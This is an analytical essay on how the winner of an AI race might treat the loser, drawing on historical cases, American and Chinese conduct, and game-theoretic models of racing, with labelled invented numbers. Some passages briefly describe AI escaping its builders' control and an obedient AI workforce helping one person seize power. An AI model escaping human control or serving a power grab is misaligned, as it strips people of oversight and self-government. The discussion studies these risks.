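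Sabotage could still delay the leader, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it wouldn't stop AI progress, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. They also expect rivals to steal the leader's models, since AI companies can't yet keep out the best state hackers. Theft may be more useful than sabotage to a country that is behind, because it narrows the gap with less risk of war. But the country would need enough chips to run and improve the stolen models.

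Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side would face a sudden, complete defeat. If he is right, most of the older restraints would survive. If AI progress instead accelerated suddenly, the promise not to attack would greatly help whichever country was ahead.

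### Voters, laws and people who can refuse

Public opinion has sometimes protected defeated peoples, but often late. After reports of Trotha's order to shoot the Herero reached Berlin, the German government made the Kaiser withdraw it, but it had been in force for about two months. Many survivors then died in labour camps. An international campaign against forced labour in the Congo helped end King Leopold's personal rule there in 1908, more than 20 years after his rule began.

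Voters may also accept great harm to foreigners. In 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the attack, and about as many approved when the number of dead civilians rose to 2 million. A decisive AI winner wouldn't face that choice, because it could win without risking its soldiers. This might make its voters less willing to kill civilians, but with fewer of their own soldiers dying, there would also be less pressure to end a war.

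Laws, too, are often written on the assumption that wars need soldiers. An American president has to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities and withdraw them within about 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as hostilities, partly because they put few Americans in danger. Patell and Guest point out that a bill proposed in 2014 to strengthen these rules covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack lasting an hour might meet neither condition. They suggest that Congress could close such gaps now, and limit the president's power to keep covert operations from most of its members.

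The people who have to carry out a leader's orders can also refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Soldiers and police have protected people they regard as enemies or inferiors much less reliably. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once, though others dropped out later.

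Even a few refusals can matter, because people who object can also leak documents, delay orders or warn the victims. AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers, analysts and officials with systems that do as they are told. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that an AI workforce loyal to one person could help that person seize power at home. Voters in the winning country would then lose their influence too, and foreigners could no longer hope that those voters would protect them. But designers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such systems might refuse far more consistently than the men at Józefów did, as long as nobody could retrain them.

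The norm against conquest depends partly on other states punishing anyone who breaks it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council imposed an embargo within four days, and a coalition drove Iraq out the next year. Nobody could do this to a state that had won an AI race decisively. The norm might still influence a winner whose own people believed that taking land was wrong. Even then, it would protect a loser's borders better than its self-government, as in Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in 2026.

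### Which restraints would survive?

In the table, a modest lead means that rivals can still resist the winner and hope to close the gap. With a large but temporary lead, the winner could impose its will for some years but expects others to catch up.

| Restraint | Modest lead | Large but temporary lead | Permanent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the loser against another power | Survives | Survives only if another power is close behind | Disappears |
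| Expectation of decline | Survives | Survives if the winner believes that its lead will end | Disappears once the winner is sure of its lead |
| Cost of breaking promises | Survives, because other states can retaliate | Weak, unless others hold something that the winner still needs | Disappears, unless the winner's AI enforces the promises |
| Nuclear retaliation | Survives | Probably survives if the loser protects its weapons in time | Unknown, and likely to weaken |
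| Voters and laws | Survive, with a mixed record | Weaker if the winner needs few soldiers | Survive only if voters and courts control the AI |
| Soldiers and officials who refuse orders | Survive | Weaken as machines replace people | Disappear, unless the AI can refuse |
| Norm against conquest | Survives, mainly for borders | Survives through belief and fear of later punishment | Survives only if the winner believes in it |

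## Who would the winner be, and what do its aims and conduct suggest?

Most people who want to win the AI race expect the winner to be the United States or China, and think it matters a great deal which. China's government is much more repressive at home, but the United States has attacked or overthrown foreign governments far more often since 1945. Both countries have always had rivals to worry about, so their past conduct is an uncertain guide to what they would do without any. A small group inside one of these countries, or an AI that nobody controls, might also end up in charge.

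### The case for an American victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known version of the case in Situational Awareness. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey one person, and use surveillance and lie detection to find anyone disloyal. That would prevent the kind of coups and revolts that brought down earlier dictatorships. He admits that he doesn't know what Chinese leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone. But he thinks counting on that would be a terrible bet, given the history of such regimes, and writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all".

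He supports democracy because he isn't sure what the right values are, and free countries can discover and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship could not do. His argument therefore doesn't require American values to be better.

Aschenbrenner also proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the Soviet Union and China keep the bombs they already had. Aschenbrenner's deal would ask America's main rival to accept limits that the treaty placed only on countries without nuclear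 weapons. In that respect it is closer to the Baruch Plan, which Stalin refused.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a coalition instead. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and chip-making machines, deny them to adversaries and defend each other against AI attacks. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, the coalition could "contain and outcompete" the remaining repressive governments.

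The two plans would leave a loser with different things.

| | Benefits of AI | Government | Its own advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that accepts Aschenbrenner's deal | A share of the peaceful uses | Kept, with a promise of noninterference | Only what the nonproliferation rules allow |
| Country that joins Amodei's coalition | Faster access to medicines and other advances | Kept, if it gives up AI-powered repression | Allowed, with shared chips and common safety rules |
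| Country that stays outside | Whatever it can make or buy | Kept, but under growing pressure | Only with chips from outside the coalition |

China's present government could survive Aschenbrenner's deal but perhaps not Amodei's plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes an earlier version from 2024, in which the coalition would use AI to defeat censorship and offer its benefits to countries that helped promote democracy. Many Chinese people might welcome the fall of their government as a liberation, as Poles did in 1989. But Amodei described the result he wanted as an "eternal 1991", and the years after 1991 were disastrous for many Russians.

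In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing exactly what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China, and the Chinese government responds with a crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese laboratories, seek UN approval to bomb them, license its AI to China, or grow quickly for a year until China catches up. Gwern also asks who "you" refers to in such plans, and why anyone expects the government of the day to follow them.

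Unlike many advocates of racing, Aschenbrenner and Amodei at least have answers. But Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what the United States should do if China refused the deal, which is when the loser would be in most danger. Neither he nor Amodei could choose the president who would make the decision.

### What China has done

Aschenbrenner's evidence against the Chinese Communist Party mostly concerns how it treats people it already rules. From 2017 the party put about a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. It also censors private messages and has pressured families over what their relatives did abroad. Amodei ranks the party first among the groups he fears might misuse AI to seize power, ahead of democratic governments and AI companies. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

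Hong Kong was closer to the position of a country that has lost a race. In 1984 China signed a treaty with Britain that promised the city a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the handover of 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, under which the authorities jailed most of the leading opposition politicians, and the next year it changed the election rules so that only candidates it considered patriots could stand. Hong Kong's people are still rich and live unusually long lives, but they lost most of their autonomy 27 years before the promise was due to expire. The city's economy had meanwhile fallen from about 18 per cent of the size of mainland China's to about 2 per cent, so Beijing had much less to lose by breaking its promise.

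China's treatment of foreign states it has beaten is harder to interpret because there are few cases. In 1962 it defeated India in a border war, then withdrew from the land it had taken in the east but kept a disputed plateau in the west. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, wrecked several towns and left within a month. These withdrawals may not show restraint, because staying would have been difficult. Winter was about to close the Himalayan passes in 1962, and Vietnam had a Soviet ally. China has kept the islands it seized from South Vietnam in 1974. It has also kept Tibet, which had governed itself for almost 40 years before China's army entered in 1950.

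### What China says it wants

In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) concluded that China is a status quo power, more worried about its own stability than interested in expansion. American officials and scholars often say instead that China wants to dominate Asia or the world. Kang, Wong and Chan tested that claim against 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, using computer-assisted text analysis to follow three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". China's main aims concern its borders, its foreign trade, and its claims to Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Most of these are at least as old as the nineteenth century, and they have not grown as China has become stronger.

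An obvious objection is that a government planning to dominate others would hardly announce it. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that reprints part of the article, replies that China repeats its peaceful message to its own schoolchildren and party members, which makes the message hard to contradict later. It also accuses sceptics of believing only the threatening half of what Chinese leaders say. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking “What China Wants”*, accepts that the article is a needed challenge to the consensus, but points out that the party may not itself believe what it wants people to believe.

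Other critics dispute the method and the history. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in the letters published as *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), warn that counting words can miss the euphemisms Beijing uses when it criticises the United States. The letters also argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its clashes with neighbours show that it takes more risks to pursue them as it grows stronger. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss falls between the two camps. According to Stanford's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, she finds China "hyperactive" on Taiwan, Hong Kong and its maritime claims, but willing to compromise on some land borders when that improves security at home.

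Kang and colleagues' evidence is more useful for predicting what China will do over the next few years than what it would do after a decisive AI victory. China's economy grew from 1.2 trillion dollars in 2000 to 17 trillion in 2023, but China never came close to being able to dictate terms to the United States. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army and few overseas ambitions, but by the end of 1898 it had annexed Hawaii and taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

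Limited aims would also protect some losers much better than others. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* identifies control of Taiwan as China's one clear foreign aspiration and notes that the Taiwanese strongly oppose it. If Kang and colleagues are right, Americans might keep their government after a Chinese victory, while 23 million Taiwanese would probably lose theirs.

### Would the party be more careful with AI?

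Some people who distrust the Chinese government still think it might handle superintelligence more safely. The Communist Party's first concern is to stay in power, so it should see a machine it can't control as a threat. It already makes companies pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public. It has also accepted slower progress for other goals. After Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, Beijing held back purchases to protect its own chip makers. Chinese courts have ruled that a company can't dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs.

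The party might still fail to notice a dangerous AI in time, because officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese laboratory under pressure to catch up might conceal a problem in the same way.

China's caution about AI might reduce the chance that everyone loses, but it would do little for a country China had defeated. The fear of losing power that makes the party cautious could also lead it to forbid other countries to build advanced AI, or to silence its critics abroad.

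### The same test for the United States

The American government has been more open than the Chinese government about wanting to dominate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the first line of the 2025 US AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for "global dominance in AI". China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Taken literally, these documents make the United States look like the more dangerous winner, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is closer to a commercial goal than to conquest. Anyone who discounts Chinese promises of peace as propaganda should be just as careful about taking an American slogan literally.

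American conduct towards the weak has varied widely. The United States rebuilt Germany and Japan, but it also destroyed most of the native societies in the lands it expanded into. In the Philippines, it crushed an independence movement between 1899 and 1902, in a war that killed perhaps 200,000 civilians, mostly through hunger and disease. It later promised the country independence and granted it in 1946. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts more than 60 covert American attempts during the Cold War to change foreign governments, some of them elected.

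Recent US conduct gives weaker countries less reason for confidence. The United States attacked Iran and Venezuela in 2026. It also pressed Denmark, a NATO ally, to give up Greenland, and President Trump refused for months to rule out force. A hostile Current Affairs review of Amodei's essay accuses him of the simplistic view that good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and cites the invasion of one country and an attempt to starve another.

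The United States has used force abroad much more than China, which has fought no major war since 1979. The United States has also had far more opportunity, with bases and allies on every inhabited continent. But it has often left when asked. It closed its last base in the Philippines in 1992, a year after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on bases. Its courts, newspapers and elections have exposed and sometimes ended abuses abroad. Those institutions are the best reason to prefer an American winner, provided they survive the victory.

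### How the leaders treat rivals now

Both governments already decide who may have advanced AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China, and on 19 November 2026 it also restricted their use by Chinese companies in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's current name for all AI, says the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, but not in ways that threaten its security.

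Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The largest AI companies train their models on more than 100,000 chips.

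The rule also affects countries that aren't rivals. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips too, because of worries about smuggling, with an exception for American companies operating there. A country that isn't competing in the race can therefore lose access because its neighbours or customers are Chinese. But the rule also formally abolished most of a Biden-era plan to sort the whole world into tiers of access.

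China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies on 16 October 2026, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents used in defence, central government work or vital infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers deploying abroad models that contain restricted technology, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

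China currently gives away more than the United States, since its companies publish most of the best models that anyone can download. But sharing makes sense for a country that is behind and wants customers, so it is weak evidence of what China would share if it were ahead. The draft suggests that Beijing is starting to think about what to keep. American companies mostly keep their best models private and don't offer them in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they operate.

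Both countries are willing to let foreigners use some of their AI but try to stop rivals from making their own. If the winner continued this policy, people in the losing country might get good medicines and cheap services from machines that others owned and could switch off. But the policy might soften after a victory, as American policy towards German industry did after 1945. Rivalry hasn't prevented all cooperation. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that when China published its draft, the two governments were making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents.

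### A winner that is not a state

Even if a country won the race, its people could lose. Amodei worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a handful able to command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Aschenbrenner describes the same danger in a dictatorship, but a robot army would also obey an American president or general who ignored the courts. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that it isn't clear whether the winning state would stay stable internally. Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch.

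AI companies might also take power, and Amodei, who runs one, lists them among the threats. He compares them to the East India Company, a British trading firm that conquered much of India with a private army. The company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765. When famine killed a large part of the population in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes, and its revenue in 1771 was higher than before the famine. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858. King Leopold's personal rule of the Congo is a similar case, since the worst abuses declined after the Belgian state took over.

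Both cases suggest that conquered people suffer when their ruler answers only to himself or to shareholders, though two cases can't establish a rule, and states have done equally terrible things. Most of the evidence about generous winners comes from governments that had to consider voters, allies and budgets. We could infer little from it about a dozen people who controlled a superintelligence and needed none of these.

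The winning country's aims and conduct would be an even weaker guide to how an AI that escaped human control would behave. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others the "dominance doctrine", and note that it assumes the builders can control the AI. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" agree about how powerful such an AI would be but expect it to escape. The physicist Max Tegmark, who takes this second view, calls a strategy like Amodei's "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, because he expects the winner to lose control of its own machines.

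### Needs or flags?

Some people doubt that the winner's nationality matters much, because a winner's needs affect its behaviour more. Much evidence supports this. Britain drove Aboriginal Australians off their land but taxed Indian farmers on theirs. Prussia spared Austria and annexed Hanover in the same year. The United States left Saddam Hussein in power in 1991 and overthrew him in 2003.

A winner's needs don't fully explain its conduct, though. Germany occupied Warsaw in both world wars and wanted food and labour from Poland each time. In 1915 it let the city reopen a Polish university, and the next year it proclaimed a Polish kingdom under German control. After 1939, under leaders who believed that Poles were an inferior race, it closed the universities and murdered many of the professors.

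A decisive AI winner might need nothing from the loser. Its treatment of the loser would then depend much more on what its leaders wanted. A country's leaders can change completely in a single election, or in the 24 years between two occupations of the same city. Who governed the winning country at the time, and whether anyone could still remove them, would therefore be a better guide to the loser's treatment than which country won.

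## How far should the record change beliefs and choices about racing?

Racing to build advanced AI usually means accepting more danger for everyone in exchange for a better chance of winning. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how the winner would treat the loser. There is some historical evidence about that, but small changes in which cases are included can reverse the conclusion.

### "Better dead than Red"

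Suppose winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe for everyone is worth 0. Losing safely to a rival is worth v, which for most people lies in between. Imagine a country that is certain to lose safely unless it takes a gamble that will bring either safe victory or catastrophe. It should take the gamble only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − v. If v is 0.9, it should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, and if v is 0.3, up to 70 per cent.

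Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that governments will act as if v were very low. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Anyone who meant it literally put v below 0. But an official could accept the double-digit risks that Hendrycks and colleagues fear without holding such an extreme view. With v at 0.85, a 10 per cent risk is worth taking if defeat is otherwise certain, though the official may be wrong to treat defeat as certain.

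The physicist Arthur Compton took almost the opposite view of risk. When scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If the only alternative to the bomb had been certain Nazi victory, his threshold would put v at 0.999997. The value is so high because he thought extinction was so much worse than either Nazi rule or victory that the difference between those two hardly mattered, not because he thought life under the Nazis would be almost as good as victory.

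### How fear of losing makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how attitudes to losing affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so an effort of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

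Teams also feel "enmity" (e) towards each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, which is the same quantity as v. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose n teams all choose the same safety effort s, and one of them cuts its effort by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d ÷ μ, and it values winning over losing by s × e. But it already had a one-in-n chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk d of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

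s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

This gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if the result is above 1. Greater enmity and more competitors both lower safety effort. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about who is ahead. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, with μ again set to 1.

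| Value of losing (v) | Teams know nothing about capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

If both teams know who is ahead, the leader can be careful without being overtaken only when its lead is large compared with the enmity between them. A runner-up that hates losing will take bigger risks to catch up, so the leader has to take bigger risks to stay in front.

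Beliefs about losing therefore affect the danger even if they are wrong. Two well-informed teams run a 67 per cent risk of disaster if they value defeat at zero, and a 19 per cent risk if they value it at 0.8. If past defeats show that governments fear losing too much, teaching them this history could make a race safer.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model gives every team the same enmity and leaves out theft, sabotage and war. It also stops at an enmity of 1, so it doesn't cover people who would rather die than see a rival win.

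### When a model counts defeat as zero

Several later models give the loser nothing at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study devices on AI chips that would let countries check how others use them. They ask when a country would keep to an agreement that limits AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a country cheats, the other side finds out and a race begins, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cheating pays only if

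1.5 × 0.9 × chance of winning > 1

so the cheater would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat like catastrophe is "likely not realistic", since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. They add that correcting this could make cheating more tempting.

The effect can be large. If losing were worth half as much as winning, or 0.75 on their scale, a country would gain by cheating with just a 48 per cent chance of winning. A country that expected an even contest would then break the agreement. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom a milder defeat makes everyone safer. But their teams are already racing, and a milder defeat makes them less reckless. Nobody loses under an agreement that holds, so there a milder defeat makes starting a race less frightening.

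In Katzke and Futerman's model, a milder defeat can also help an agreement. They give each country 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to 6 per cent. A country can trust a less reliable rival if betrayal wouldn't ruin it. Whether milder treatment of losers strengthens or weakens agreements depends on whether governments' fear of being cheated outweighs their temptation to cheat.

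Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. Many theories of international politics assume that states care above all about their own survival, so the example treats Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Building superintelligence then gives the government a 90 per cent chance of survival and not building it gives 80 per cent, so it builds. But suppose China would keep control of its AI, and the government would be content if nobody built superintelligence. Not building it would then be the better choice if v were above 0.5. The example is meant to show how such a government would reason, and Katzke and Futerman point out that survival matters more for humanity.

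The payoff tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing likewise give 0 to a country that holds back while its rival races. In one version, a country gets 1 if both race and 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the country itself races. If being left behind were worth more than 1, racing would never be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case against racing.

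### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. If a country races, it has a 20 per cent risk of causing or suffering a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, it wins 70 per cent of the time. If it holds back, the risk falls to 10 per cent, but it wins only 40 per cent of the time.

Value of racing = 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v)

Value of holding back = 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6v)

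Racing and holding back are worth the same when v, the value of losing, is two-thirds. Racing is better below that value and worse above it. With v at 0, racing is worth 0.56 and holding back 0.36. With v at 0.9, racing is worth 0.78 and holding back 0.85.

The break-even point moves a long way if the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 |
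| Racing has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe | 0.82 |
| Racing has a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe | 0.39 |
| Racing wins 60 per cent of the time | 0.55 |
| Racing wins 80 per cent of the time | 0.74 |
| The country is behind, and wins 30 per cent of the time by racing and 10 per cent by holding back | 0.60 |

The decision to race depends most on how much risk racing adds. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the chance of doom is 20 percentage points higher with a mediocre safety team that has to rush than with a careful one that has years to work. If racing added that much risk, only a fairly dark view of defeat would justify it.

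Some advocates of racing deny that it adds any risk. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to slow down at the dangerous moment and get safety right. If racing and holding back had the same risk, racing would be better for any v below 1, and the history of defeated states would hardly matter. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would work this way, because China might attack before it was secure and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers want. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader uses its lead for safety only if the runner-up is far enough behind.

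The example also treats the chances as fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A bitter race could also lower v by leaving the winner angrier or more afraid of the loser. But a country that raced and narrowly lost might have better AI to bargain with than if it had held back.

Katzke and Futerman fear that victory would also end democracy at home. If it did, and victory were therefore worth only 0.9 to the country's citizens, the break-even value of v would fall from 0.67 to 0.60.

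### Estimating v from past cases

One way to estimate v is to give a value to each of several groups of past cases, called reference classes, and weight the groups by how closely they resemble an AI race. The values and weights below are also invented, though they roughly fit what happened.

| Reference class | Value to the loser | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern defeated powers, such as Germany and Japan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.320 |
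| Peoples who faced far better weapons, such as the Mexica and the Herero | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Powers overtaken in peacetime, such as Britain | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.665 |

The estimate of 0.665 is almost exactly the break-even point, with racing worth 0.7196 and holding back worth 0.7191.

Moving a tenth of the total weight from peoples who faced far better weapons to powers overtaken in peacetime raises the estimate to 0.74 and makes holding back better by about 0.02. Moving a tenth the other way lowers the estimate to 0.59 and makes racing better by about the same amount. Two people could therefore agree on every historical fact and every risk but disagree about racing because one thinks an AI race is slightly more like Britain's decline than the other does.

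The values in the table are just as open to dispute, because people could reasonably weight welfare and autonomy differently. Suppose modern defeated powers score 0.95 for welfare and 0.5 for autonomy. Counting welfare twice as heavily as autonomy gives the 0.8 in the table. Counting them equally gives 0.725, which lowers the overall estimate to 0.635 and makes racing the better choice.

An AI race might not resemble any of these cases. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of this, and has no idea how a loser would fare in that case, could put the estimate anywhere between 0.47 and 0.77. The break-even point is well inside that range.

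### Choosing the cases to suit the conclusion

History can frighten or reassure people, depending on which examples they hear. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico. The comparison describes the gap in power, but it also brings to mind what the Spanish did next. Someone who wants to reassure people can point to West Germany and Japan, which lost completely and later became rich.

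Writers also use Germany, Japan and Russia to predict how the loser of an AI race would behave. Germany accepted a smaller military role and helped build the European Union. Japan became an economic power under American protection. These cases suggest that a defeated country might decide it is better off giving up the contest. Russia never permanently accepted second place, which suggests that a loser might wait, rearm and try again. China kept a low profile abroad for decades while it grew richer, then became more assertive.

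How a loser behaves and how the winner treats it are separate questions, but each affects the other. Germany and Japan found it easier to accept defeat because their conqueror let them prosper and protected them. A winner that expected the loser to behave like Russia would have a reason to keep it weak. The three countries are also too few, and their experiences too different, to show how a typical loser behaves.

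Choosing cases by their features instead of their outcomes makes it harder to pick ones that suit a conclusion. The features that seem to have mattered most are whether the loser could hit back, whether the winner needed the loser's help, whether the winner wanted inhabited land, and what the winner's leaders believed. A country a few months behind in AI would still have its army and nuclear weapons, so Britain and the Soviet Union are reasonable comparisons. A country facing a decisive and permanent lead would be as helpless as the peoples that European empires conquered, though the winner might have no settlers who wanted the loser's farmland.

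This makes v depend on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing is much less frightening if AI doesn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could resist together and might catch up. People who expect total domination have the strongest reason to race, but they are also the least justified in taking comfort from Germany and Japan. People who think those two countries are good comparisons should probably doubt that the winner's power would be total, and if it isn't, winning matters less too.

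Alexander gives a reason to expect decent treatment even from an all-powerful winner. He argues that a completely secure dictator in a world without scarcity would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and that most people aren't that sadistic. But ideology can also motivate brutality. The Nazi leaders who planned to starve millions of Slavs thought they were improving the world, and greater wealth wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds. Alexander himself includes a regime with "abhorrent values" among the ways humanity could survive AI and still lose most of its future.

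### How much a handful of cases should move anyone

Even well-chosen cases may deserve only limited weight, because many of them, such as the defeated countries of 1945, aren't independent of each other.

A rough way to allow for this is to treat the initial belief as if it came from a certain number of cases, then average those with the new ones. Suppose someone starts with v at 0.3 and holds that belief about as firmly as if it rested on four independent cases. If the historical record gives 0.665 and also counts as four independent cases, the new estimate is 0.48. If the same person wrongly counted the record as 32 independent cases, the estimate would be 0.62. In the invented example, racing is better by 0.055 at 0.48 and by 0.013 at 0.62.

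People who start from extreme positions should therefore change their views the most. How well life turned out in West Germany, Japan and Britain counts against the view that defeat is worth nothing, and what happened to the Herero counts against the view that it is nearly harmless. People who already put v at around a half or two-thirds should mainly become less certain.

### Gains and losses without precedent

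Past winners usually became somewhat richer or more powerful than the loser, but not a thousand times richer. If winning an AI race did make a country a thousand times richer, a loser that kept everything it has today might still have almost nothing by comparison.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if governments thought twice the territory and resources were twice as good, winning might be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as an agreement that preserved the present balance. If governments cared little about anything beyond what they already had, winning would be worth hardly more than the agreement. A loser that kept a position just as good as it would have had under the agreement would have a v of 0.1 if winning were worth 10 times as much as the agreement, 0.5 if it were worth twice as much, and 0.91 if it were worth 1.1 times as much. Only 0.91 is above the break-even point in the invented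 example, although the loser's position is the same in all three cases.

Most people's wishes are closer to the modest end. A family with a good home, good health care and no fear of the police would probably not think its life would be ten times as good if its country ruled the world. But some leaders might think so, and they make the decisions about racing.

Counting future generations can raise v. Suppose losing to a rival is 10 units worse for a country than winning, while extinction is 1,000 units worse because nobody is ever born again. Then v is 0.99. Compton reasoned roughly this way. His reasoning assumes that the world after defeat would be worth living in, which might not be true under a permanent and cruel dictatorship.

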